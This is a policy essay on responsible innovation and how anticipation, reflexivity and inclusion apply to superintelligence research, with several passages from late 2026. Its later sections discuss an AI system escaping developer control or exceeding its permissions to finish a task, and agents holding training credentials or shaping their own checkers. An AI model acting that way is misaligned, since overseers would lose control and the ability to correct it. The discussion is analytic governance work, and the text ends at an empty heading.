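# Responsible innovation, superintelligence research and long-term risk in technology policy

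## Responsible innovation, technology assessment and superintelligence: the basic ideas

Responsible innovation is a set of norms for steering research and innovation while their course can still change. European policymakers usually call it responsible research and innovation (RRI). It developed in the 2000s and early 2010s, largely among social scientists who studied fields such as nanotechnology and geoengineering. It builds on the older practice of technology assessment, which is the organised study of a technology's possible effects to inform public decisions.

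Research aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, is a hard case for these norms because it raises the question of what a research community owes the public when its declared goal might cause a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen. The developers themselves accept that the danger is real. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, lists misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption among the risks of AI "generally smarter than humans". In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Ordinary product testing helps only partly, because testers check a finished product for harms they already know how to look for.

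### From technology assessment to responsible innovation

Technology assessment began as a service to legislatures. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, since closed, and several European parliaments later set up similar offices. In parliamentary technology assessment, analysts gather evidence about a technology, lay out the policy options and report to elected members. Scientists and engineers keep developing the technology in the meantime, so a report may arrive when the design is already hard to change. This is one half of what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control.

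Later forms of technology assessment take place alongside the research. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, brings developers, users and affected people together while the design is still open. Real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002, attaches social scientists to a research programme as it runs. They follow the laboratory work, study how public attitudes are forming and report their findings to the researchers. The Human Genome Project followed a different model. Nick Beckstead's notes, *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (2014), record Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, summing up that model as "have some ethicists think about things on the side".

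The field has never settled on one method. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Their sample of the concepts in use has more than sixty entries, nine of them varieties of technology assessment, and they describe responsible innovation as "underdetermined" and "contested". Still, two definitions recur.

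René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission, defines responsible research and innovation as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other". Together they consider whether the innovation process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. Von Schomberg and Hankins (2019), in *International handbook on responsible innovation*, say that this wording captures what the field has in common, although von Schomberg was assessing his own definition.

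*A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013) begins its argument with a flying machine that the priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão offered to the king of Portugal at the beginning of the eighteenth century. Gusmão warned that criminals would use it to flee abroad. The king gave him the sole right to perfect it and threatened imitators with death. Under this model, responsibility meant deciding who could hold the invention. In modern markets, by contrast, anyone may buy the product, and the state requires proof of its efficacy, quality and safety before it goes on sale.

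Von Schomberg objects that under this arrangement the state and the manufacturer are responsible for a technology's risks, but nobody is responsible for whether it does any good. Sales serve as the measure of benefit, and governments justify research spending by its effect on the whole economy. He cites an estimate that meeting the EU's target of spending 3% of GDP on research could create 3.7 million jobs and add close to €800 billion to annual GDP by 2025. The estimate does not depend on which technologies the spending produces.

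He also recognizes that doing better is difficult. Surgeons adapted Kinect, a Microsoft motion sensor for computer games, to help with keyhole surgery, a use that Microsoft had not foreseen and that no funding panel could have weighed in advance. Citizens also disagree about what a good life is. He proposes taking the aims of research from the Treaty on European Union, which Europeans have already agreed on democratically and whose commitments include sustainable development, social justice and a competitive economy. These aims can conflict, and the treaty has little influence over American companies that spend private capital. The gap he describes is still evident in AI, as is the king's question of who should hold the invention. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI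 development partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The other standard definition is "taking care of the future through collective stewardship" of present science and innovation. *Responsible research and innovation and the challenges of co-creation* treats it as the most common understanding of the term. It comes from Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, who worked out their framework partly through a publicly funded British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The framework has four dimensions. A laboratory that plans to train an AI system to do AI research can serve as an imaginary example for each:

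- Anticipation means exploring plausible consequences of a technology in order to prepare for them, without claiming to predict which will happen. Before training starts, the laboratory works out what its staff would do if the system wrote code faster than they could review it.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions, purposes and interests. Staff who own shares in the company ask how far this colours their belief that the project is safe.
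- Inclusion means giving people outside the research a real part in judging its aims and risks. Citizens and independent scientists help to judge whether automating AI research is a worthwhile aim at all, before the laboratory has committed itself.
- Responsiveness is the capacity to change, slow or stop research in the light of new knowledge. The laboratory puts off the training run because early tests show that staff cannot follow what the system is doing.

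Stilgoe and his co-authors call the dimensions "integrated" with good reason, since a laboratory gains very little from consulting the public if it would change nothing as a result. They designed the framework for the UK's research councils and argue that it applies more widely. That argument needs some care, because a research council can withhold money from a project that ignores its conditions, whereas a company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to do so. Brundage, who called the 2013 paper the field's gold standard, thought such frameworks were more useful for finding good questions and some reasonable practices than for settling particular cases.

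### Superintelligence, and three senses of "distant"

Superintelligence sets a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes as matching or exceeding human performance across most cognitive tasks. But people use the word loosely. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Reporting on his plans, Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* defined the term as systems that do tasks as well as or better than humans, which is much closer to AGI. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

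There is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, so people can disagree about whether it has arrived even when they agree on what machines can do. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. An Outlook India article from the same month still called it hypothetical. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as part of a common yardstick. This would let developers compare models with one another, but perplexity alone does not show how a model compares with the best human doctors or engineers.

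The word "distant" causes even more confusion, because someone who calls an AI catastrophe distant may mean that it is far off in time, improbable, or unlike anything people have experienced. These properties often go together, but they don't have to.

Sea-level rise is the clearest case of distance in time alone. The seas will almost certainly go on rising for centuries after emissions stop, and people on low coasts already know what flooding is like. A meltdown at a particular nuclear power station next year is distant only because it is improbable. It could happen within months, and Chernobyl and Fukushima have shown what it would involve. In July 1945, the atomic bomb was remote from anything the people of Hiroshima had experienced, but it was weeks away, and those who knew of the American programme had good reason to expect its use.

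The distinction matters because each kind of distance calls for a different argument. A discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future benefits and harms, applies to distance in time, not to unfamiliarity. Evidence about probability does not settle how much weight the year 2100 should get. Participants in the AI debate also rely on different senses of distance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes powerful AI as likely if present trends in computing power and capability continue for only a year or two. It attributes the difficulty of early policy to distance from experience, since the radical effects were not yet visible and nobody knew what shape they would take. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein instead makes a claim about probability. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote in a post that Common Dreams quoted in November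 2026, adding that the danger lies in the "technofascists" who control the software.

### Why two research communities grew apart

In the early 2010s, researchers studying catastrophe from future technologies had little to do with those studying how to govern new technologies responsibly. Beckstead belonged to the first group. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He approached Brundage, who had read most of the institute's work on AI, to learn what responsible innovation could offer on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

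The Oxford institute and scholars of responsible innovation differed first in time horizon. The institute often looked twenty years ahead or more, while the scholars kept to current issues and to what laboratories were doing or would soon do. Brundage attributed this partly to a disagreement about whether anyone can think usefully that far ahead. His colleagues believed that long-range forecasts had mostly failed, so they concluded that institutions should be robust across many plausible futures and that the capacity to adapt was worth more than knowing which future would come about.

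In the debate over nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and the chemist Richard Smalley disputed that they could work. Many scholars of responsible innovation came to see the episode as a warning against dwelling on far-off developments, and turned their attention to the nanoparticles already in laboratories.

The institute studied the consequences of a few selected technologies and often made its own recommendations. Researchers in responsible innovation instead studied the research system and how social and ethical concerns could enter research of any kind, whether or not it posed a risk of extinction.

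Brundage also said that existential-risk research focuses on the worst outcome, while much technology assessment focuses on the median one. He knew of no existing framework for technologies that would let very small, unorganised groups pose an existential threat. His colleagues also had little interest in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself. Social scientists typically found apocalyptic visions implausible and treated them as something to explain, as they might a religious movement. Brundage thought this might reflect both some ignorance of the Oxford institute's claims and a fair generalisation from a long history of similar fears.

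Brundage was a doctoral student describing a broad field, and he said he did not know all its disciplines intimately, so his remarks about what most colleagues believed are informed impressions. They still help to explain the split. A simple division of labour could account for the different time horizons and units of analysis. Median and worst cases are harder to reconcile, because a body that prepares only for the median outcome may be helpless in an extreme one, but preparing for a single extreme may waste effort on something that never happens. Brundage took a position in between, believing that the general frameworks could help to reduce catastrophic risk from AI but might be insufficient over a longer period.

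### The setting in late 2026

Since that conversation, superintelligence has become a corporate goal, and some of the people pursuing it say it is near. OpenAI turned to superintelligence around the beginning of 2025, according to UNN's *OpenAI is changing course*. Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs that June, and Microsoft started a "humanist superintelligence" team in November. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's laboratory, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. If he is right, a field that studies only what laboratories are doing now can no longer leave superintelligence to others.

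Wang's argument started from a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified, but a few days later Zvi, in *AI #196*, treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Wang inferred that intelligence no longer limits AI, and that the remaining limits are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that AI research is less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI could soon automate it and begin recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a more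 capable successor. He thought progress in biology, weapons and the economy might then outpace human understanding, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control.

The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to other fields. A computer can check a proof line by line, but a new drug or an economic policy has to be tried out in the world, so "experimentation" may remain a large gap. Wang also runs one of the laboratories competing to build superintelligence, so his claims are not independent evidence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. Still, Wang called the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy", and he repeated that "this path is not inevitable" in a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced. Brundage had similarly told Beckstead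 that scholars of science and technology stress that the course of technology is not fixed.

Newer statements from OpenAI's leaders combine high expectations for AI with calls to limit it. On 1 December 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The day before, in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want developers to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before passing each new threshold of capability, and they say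 that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

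## Anticipation: which imagined futures deserve attention

Anticipation leaves a laboratory more to decide than the other three dimensions of responsible innovation do. Its staff can imagine many consequences of an AI system that does AI research, from programmers losing their jobs to human extinction, but they cannot prepare for all of them. Scholars have argued for about twenty years over which imagined futures deserve attention. They developed most of their arguments while debating nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and later applied them to AI.

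### Four ways of thinking about the future

A prediction states what will happen, such as that AI will automate AI research by 2030. A forecast gives such an event a probability or a range of dates, so a good forecaster can be wrong about one case and still have a sound record over many. In scenario exploration, people compare several possible courses of events, often without assigning probabilities, and work out what each would mean. Anticipation doesn't require a date or a probability. For example, a hospital can rehearse for a major fire without believing that one will happen.

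David Guston, the political scientist who helped to propose real-time technology assessment, gave this last idea its best-known form. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while they can still be managed. Guston points out that "anticipation" and "capacity" share a Latin root, *capere*, to take. People deliberate about several plausible futures rather than planning for only one, which should leave them better able to respond to whichever arrives.

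Guston directed a centre at Arizona State University that tried this on nanotechnology with money from the US National Science Foundation. For foresight, its staff wrote short scenes about future products and had nanoscientists remove the technical mistakes. For public engagement, citizens in six American locations deliberated in 2008 about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In the third part, which Guston calls integration, ten doctoral students carried out twenty studies in laboratories and discussed the social side of the research with the scientists there. He argues that these activities depend on one another, since citizens need scenarios to discuss and scientists need to hear what citizens value.

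One scenario workshop was for a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result, which is the effect he wants from anticipation. However, the report comes from the centre that ran the workshop, and a willing university laboratory is an easier partner than a company racing its competitors. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he claimed only that the approach could help turn science and technology towards humane ends, not that it was a complete solution.

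His staff wanted scenes that were provocative yet grounded, but they found that nobody had a well-developed account of plausibility, a difficulty that persists. Guston suggests that plausibility could complement probability or even replace it. That helps where no one can defend a probability estimate, but the choice of futures then depends on what someone thinks sounds reasonable. Brundage's colleagues and the Oxford institute, for example, would have chosen differently.

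### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann traces the problem to how people phrase claims about the future. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) attacks a multi-step argument about technologies that would remove human limits, such as a cure for ageing.

Nordmann uses the term "speculative ethics" for ethics that relies on what he calls a "foreshortening of the conditional", which treats a merely possible future as if it were already here. For example, a speaker might say that if scientists could stop people from ageing, refusing the treatment might amount to murder. Nordmann accepts this sentence, since it is true and claims nothing about what scientists can do, but the speaker then drops the "if" and treats the consequence as a present problem. Anyone who doubts that the research can succeed is now accused of complicity in deaths, and people are told they have a duty to support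 a research programme that nobody has shown can work.

Nordmann thinks the harm is to attention. He regards ethical concern as scarce, so ethicists who spend time on immortality have less for deep brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movements and moods. Guston's centre is a small example of this scarcity. It proposed a budget of $13 million, received $6.2 million and dropped two of its four planned research themes. It cut the theme on environmental health and safety and the one on equity and political economy, but kept human identity and enhancement. Other bodies may have covered the safety questions, and the centre later took up equity again, but this is the sort of choice that worries Nordmann.

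Nordmann also describes how the "if" gets lost, for example when people extend growth curves. In 2002, paralysed patients who spelled out words through a brain–computer interface managed 2 bits a minute, and four years later they managed 40. The draft minutes of a workshop assumed a similar rate of progress and projected roughly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

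Another way is to shift the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was turning a lack of certainty into a reason for attention, and he called the prospect "incredible". Bostrom's advice has held up better on this example, since some of the world's largest technology companies already have teams whose stated goal is to go beyond human-level AI. Nordmann could still answer that being right about one technology does not make "nobody can rule it out" a good rule, because the same rule would justify attention to almost any imagined future.

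Nordmann's critique leaves room for some long-term dangers. He contrasts speculative ethics with the response to climate change, where people first asked whether the warming trend was real and then what might slow it. The important questions were about the present conditions that would decide whether the imagined future came about, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Nordmann also suggests a practical way to recognise a reasonable extrapolation, by checking whether the scenario provides a basis for research that someone is currently funding.

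### The nanotechnology case

Eric Drexler's molecular machines fit Nordmann's pattern closely. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that Drexler imagined tiny robots, built mostly of diamond, that could assemble copies of themselves from carbon-rich material such as sugar, wood or human beings. A single robot could do little damage, but the robots would keep doubling in number, as bacteria do, until they threatened everything made of carbon. According to Nordmann, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology held a more hopeful view, that if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, society had to prepare for global abundance and reorganise its economies.

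Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* set out Nordmann's critique with Drexler's machine as the opening "if". The fearful and the hopeful versions both skip the question of whether anyone could build it. Nordmann complains that enthusiasts confuse physical with technical possibility, since the laws of physics may permit a machine that no engineer can build. Nearly twenty years after his paper, nobody has built Drexler's machine. The nanotechnology that did reach the market raised the more ordinary question of whether nanoparticles are toxic, and Nordmann credits that question with starting a new discussion of how to govern risk. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* notes that when bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, the medical practices it examined had existed for a long time, whereas the would-be discipline of nanoethics had much less to examine.

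The case supports Nordmann, but less strongly than its fame suggests. It covers only one technology, and scholars retell it because the feared outcome did not happen. A fair test of his filter would also count the futures that seemed fantastic and then came true. Human-level AI, which he dismissed in the same paper, may turn out to be one of them.

According to Guston, most of the nanotechnologies on sale around 2010 gave little hint of the revolutionary potential that was the rationale for most investment in the field. If he is right, visions that were still fantasies were already helping to attract public money, and an ethicist who ignored them as incredible would have missed that influence.

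### Whether ethics can do without speculation

The philosopher Armin Grunwald, a leading figure in German technology assessment, accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that analysts make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not present the result as applied ethics. He calls this work explorative philosophy, and it draws on the interpretation of texts, anthropology and the theory of knowledge.

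Grunwald's related method, vision assessment, treats an imagined future as evidence about the people who imagine it now. Nordmann, who cites the method with approval, gives examples of the questions involved, such as how credible the claim is, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the vision implies is wrong with the world today. A promise of global abundance from molecular machines, for example, implies a complaint about present scarcity and proposes an engineering remedy for what may be a problem of distribution. An analyst can establish all this without deciding whether the machines will ever work. This also limits the method, because an official deciding whether to pay for precautions needs some view of whether the danger is real.

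The philosopher Rebecca Roache objected in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. She argued that a ban on far-fetched scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of ethicists' most important work. In her view, ethicists should focus on whatever would do most to secure what is valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports preparing for a very unlikely event if the harm would be severe enough. So even if Nordmann is right that attention is scarce, the nearest problem does not necessarily deserve it. Roache's position does require at least a rough idea of likelihood, since otherwise whoever imagined the most terrible outcome could claim most of the attention.

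In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann answered that Roache had mistaken thought experiments for speculative ethics. People who conduct a thought experiment know that its premise is counterfactual. They can picture another society and judge whether they would want to live in it. Nordmann objects to presenting such a picture as a possible future for which everyone must now prepare.

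Nordmann also came to oppose anticipatory governance, because he doubted that preparation requires any knowledge of the future. Pilots rehearse engine failure in a thunderstorm, and learner drivers expect a child to run out after a rolling ball, because they know that versions of these things have happened before. Looking too hard for the future may even cause people to miss what is happening now, as when fracking, an old idea, surprised policymakers who expected the energy supply to depend on the latest science. Guston had warned that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann replied that people can still work for a better world without trying to foresee and manage the future.

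He also argues on moral grounds that it is paternalistic to judge a future world by present standards, because people who grow up with a technology will have different values. This has some force against critics of human enhancement, since later generations may welcome what alarms people now, but almost none against concerns about extinction, since there would be no later generations. His examples of pilots and drivers are more useful, but rehearsal works only when the coming event resembles something that has already happened, and those who worry about superintelligence believe that parts of it will not.

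### What academic papers on AI catastrophe assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have since brought Nordmann's diagnosis directly into the debate over AI, using it in a review of peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI. Reinhard Heil was among the people Nordmann thanked for comments on the 2007 paper. The reviewers asked what such papers assume when they describe AI escaping human control.

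On 27 September 2024, the reviewers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for records that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for phrases such as "rogue AI". Papers had to be in English and focus primarily on existential risk, particularly the role of AI. The search returned 233 records, 74 from Web of Science and 159 from Scopus. Removing 45 duplicates left 188, and the reviewers cut these to 110 after checking the abstracts. They discarded another 29 during the full reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these papers and recorded their observations on a shared coding sheet.

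The reviewers asked three questions of the papers, the first being how authors define AI and risk and how they connect the two. Many authors measured AI against people, using the Turing test, games such as chess, or lists of abilities at which a machine would have to beat humans. Many also tied the loss of control to machines being conscious, sentient or autonomous. The reviewers found that these authors tended to assume machines would become so and seldom explained how. They also noticed authors switching from AI to AGI without defining AGI. A few papers gave no definitions and started from what AI might damage, such as the right to life.

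The second question concerned time, probability and plausibility. Papers very often calculated dates and odds, and the reviewers argue that numbers make a guess seem precise and its author seem an expert. Some papers described a sudden, unstoppable takeoff. The reviewers think this story creates pressure to act by suggesting that little time is left, but leaves unclear which warning signs to watch for. They also found dissenters, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that an explosion of machine intelligence would run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research.

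The reviewers were most critical on the third question, which was about background conditions. Authors wrote as if AI developed by itself, and almost no paper discussed the chips, data, investment, politics and institutions on which any advanced AI would depend.

From these findings the reviewers built a table of questions for judging claims about existential risk from AI. Condensed, it runs as follows:

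| What to examine | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do the authors rely on games and benchmarks as proof of progress? Do they equate human abilities with those of machines? Which metaphors do they use? |
| Assumptions about losing control | Do they define AI by speculative traits such as sentience? Do they switch from AI to AGI, and by what criteria would one become the other? What would prove that humanity had lost control? |
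| Signs of development | Do they expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances? Do they present the risk as something they can calculate? How confident or dramatic is the tone? |
| Social and material setting | Do they consider economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation, or does the argument rest on theory and models alone? |
| The speaker | Do the authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI? |

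Several of these questions would improve any argument about the future. Asking what would count as proof of lost control is especially useful, because it turns a vague fear into a claim that evidence can support or undermine. The questions about tone and motive are weaker. They give a reader reason to check a claim, but a dramatic writer who owns shares in an AI company may still be right, and companies also profit when people believe their products are safe.

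Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have, than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not support this conclusion, because they assessed how well 81 papers argue, and a danger can exist even if the arguments for it are poor. Some of their criticism also does not apply to the stronger papers. Leonard Dung, one author in the sample, describes the dangerous system by its superiority in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. A program could hack a power grid without being conscious, so doubts about machine sentience do not weaken his argument.

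The sample also has gaps. The reviewers chose the two databases because they expected indexing to guarantee rigorous argument, but they considered much of the argument they found weak. They acknowledge that the search missed some publications and apparently some scientific views, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Many people who take the risk seriously also publish elsewhere. An earlier survey the reviewers cite found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominated the debate. The sample would also exclude technical research on keeping AI systems under control if existential risk was not its main subject. The reviewers mostly report their findings as "many", "some" or "almost no" papers, so a reader cannot tell whether a fault occurs in twenty of the 81 papers or in sixty.

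The sample is also dated. The review appeared in January 2026 and cites some work from 2025, but no paper in its sample is later than September 2024. None could consider Meta's superintelligence laboratory, the claimed AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis or OpenAI's call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become. The review is good evidence about the habits of one academic literature up to autumn 2024, but judging whether AI now poses a catastrophic risk requires evidence about the systems themselves.

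### How far ahead present knowledge reaches

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, accepts much of the case against speculation but still thinks that AI ethics has to look ahead. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) criticises much of the theory of existential risk for assuming that a technology's inner properties determine its effects, whatever society it enters. But he thinks that waiting is worse when a technology can do serious harm before anyone has a remedy. He cites machine-learning systems that discriminate against minorities. Researchers showed early on that careless use would produce biased decisions, developers corrected some systems, and he judges that the harm so far has been smaller than the early literature gave reason to fear. It is difficult to prove that the warnings reduced the harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened without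 them.

Lazar says that looking ahead is most worthwhile when four conditions hold: progress is fast, discoveries may reach the public quickly, the best and worst outcomes differ greatly, and people have some influence over the result. He believes that AI meets all four, though he admits that the second is contentious. New technologies often spread slowly, but an AI company can deliver a new model to a great many people through a software update.

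To prevent bad speculation, he proposes a limit called the technological horizon, which encloses the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and present society. Ethicists need both kinds of knowledge. If they imagine an AI system unrelated to any that exists, nothing constrains their guesses and they cannot influence its design. If they also imagine a different society, they have to invent an entire world before they can say what the system would do to it.

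Inside the horizon, Lazar wants ethicists to look for particular hazards and opportunities instead of forecasting overall outcomes. His main example is the language-model agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without direct supervision. Such agents might stall for years, match a competent human user or far surpass one. In each case, an ethicist can ask what would follow in an economy where a few large platforms already hold great power. Lazar expects the agents to concentrate that power further unless something counteracts this. He does not claim this is inevitable, and designers and regulators can use the analysis to see where they could intervene.

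It is harder to decide whether transformative AI lies inside the horizon. Lazar uses the term for AI that would rapidly change almost every part of society and whose abilities are hard to foresee in detail. He reduces the matter to two questions: whether such AI will come from systems relevantly similar to present ones, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does today when it arrives. Anyone who answers no, he says, should regard the ethics of transformative AI as neither feasible nor urgent.

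Lazar answers yes to both. He sees a non-trivial chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade, probably built by today's leading companies with an architecture much like that of current models. His argument therefore relies on a forecast, which Guston and Nordmann had each tried to do without. The sooner transformative AI comes, the more present knowledge will apply to it, so someone who expects it in fifty years could accept Lazar's method and reach the opposite conclusion.

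The definition is also somewhat unstable, because a technology that changes every part of society will not leave society looking familiar for long. Lazar recognises this, and thinks that where AI would affect everything, holding the rest of the world constant is riskier than letting it vary. He prefers accounts that trace how present institutions would change step by step to descriptions of a finished new world.

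### One claim under three tests

The claim that an AI system automates AI research and then escapes its developers' control describes two events, and the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

Nordmann's test begins with research that someone is funding. Automated AI research passes easily, since Alexandr Wang of Meta expects it soon and superintelligence has become a corporate goal. The plan to automate this research therefore deserves scrutiny now, as a plan. An AI escaping human control is a further "if" that needs its own evidence about how present systems behave when their permissions block a task and how well laboratories can detect and stop them. Someone who moves straight from automated research to life under a rogue AI has dropped both conditions. By analogy with the climate, Nordmann's approach would support studying the trend and how to halt it, and would set aside the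 ethics of a world that machines already rule.

An analyst who followed Grunwald would start with the wording of the claim. "Escape" suggests a prisoner who wants to get out, whereas a system might exceed its permissions because that helped it finish a task its developers had set. "Control" implies that the developers have control at present and are the right people to have it. When Altman and Brockman wrote that people must remain in control of the future, they were speaking for OpenAI, which builds the systems in question, so the analyst would ask how the appeal affects the company's standing with governments. This analysis would clarify what the claim assumes and whom it serves, but it would not establish whether a regulator should expect an escape.

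Lazar's horizon divides the claim into an early and a late stage. The first laboratory to automate its research will probably use a descendant of today's language-model agents, under laws and commercial pressures that people already understand. That stage has specific hazards. An agent may hold passwords to the computers that train it, and it may help build the system that will later check its work. Developers can restrict its access, keep records that it cannot alter and require a person to approve each training run. After AI has designed many generations of successors, the systems and the society around them may be unlike anything familiar, so detailed plans for that stage would have very little basis.

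The early stage therefore passes both Nordmann's test and Lazar's, and most of the planning should focus on it. The late stage still matters to a decision people can make now. If a laboratory cannot explain how anyone would supervise the tenth successor, that is a reason to decide in advance who may authorise the second.

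## Reflexivity and inclusion: who examines the purpose of superintelligence research, and who decides

Someone who decides whether a laboratory may train its next AI system can ask whether that system is safe enough, and whether the laboratory should be trying to build superintelligence at all. Reflexivity covers both questions, but researchers take up the safety question more readily because they can answer it without doubting the purpose of their work.

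The purpose of research is uncontroversial in most fields. Scientists testing a malaria vaccine may argue about doses and side effects, but hardly anyone doubts that preventing malaria is worthwhile. In superintelligence research, the goal itself creates the danger, so reflecting on safety repeatedly raises questions about the goal. If researchers find that nobody could supervise a system far more intelligent than its makers, that finding bears on whether to build such a system as well as how to design it.

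Altman and Brockman came close to addressing the question of purpose when they put human control ahead of building superintelligence at all. Developers can reply that a rival would build it anyway, as Amodei does in his argument about authoritarian states. This reply is serious, but it concerns who should build superintelligence first and does not establish that anyone should want to build it. It also loses most of its force if the rivals would agree to stop.

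### Brundage's verdict on AI governance

Five years after his conversation with Beckstead, Miles Brundage used his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), to assess AI governance against all four dimensions of responsible innovation. He found anticipation underdeveloped, inclusion narrow, reflexivity too low and responsiveness minimal. Guston chaired his dissertation committee.

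On anticipation, he found many roadmaps and predictions, but they had little in common in their methods and focused more on technical trends and extreme outcomes than on the indirect effects of an increasingly automated society. On reflexivity, he cited a survey in which AI researchers wrongly assumed that their colleagues shared their expectations about how long particular advances would take. Brundage had proposed in 2015 that researchers ask how different kinds of AI could affect society and how the answer should change their research goals. Researchers who don't know they disagree about timelines have probably not discussed these questions together.

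Brundage compared two American exercises in inclusion. NASA wanted the public's views on protecting the Earth from asteroids and on exploiting them, and it had several plausible options to choose from. The organisers brought a representative sample of lay people to two meetings and ran an online discussion. Participants studied introductory material, explored scenarios and put questions to experts, who answered in anonymous text to reduce bias. Public engagement was also a stated aim of the White House's 2016 workshops on AI, but these consisted largely of lectures followed by questions, and the speakers presented a fairly narrow range of futures. Brundage had helped at one of the NASA meetings and attended two of the White House workshops.

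Inclusion in AI more often meant recruiting women and members of racial minorities into the field. There are good reasons to do that, but a diverse laboratory can still make decisions for everyone outside it.

Responsiveness was the weakest area. The Asilomar Principles, from a 2017 AI conference, state that research should aim at beneficial intelligence, but they give engineers little help with daily decisions. More specific rules were not necessarily more effective. British principles from 2011 stated that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, yet Hanson Robotics presented its robot Sophia as a being with interests of its own, and Saudi Arabia gave it honorary citizenship. Brundage also saw signs of what Guston calls the "politics of novelty", in which advocates describe a technology as new when they want funding and as ordinary when someone proposes to govern it.

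His verdict is one insider's judgement, not a measurement, and he had taken part in some of the events he described, including OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2, but it is still a useful baseline. By November 2025, companies with the most advanced models were routinely taking technical and procedural measures against misuse, according to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). Governments had begun to set minimum requirements, for example in the EU's AI Act. But progress was uneven. Small and medium-sized firms said that harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority, and the largest companies varied in how openly they explained their methods.

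Most of these changes concern whether a product is safe enough. Inclusion has probably changed least, because several companies have adopted superintelligence as a goal on their own authority.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

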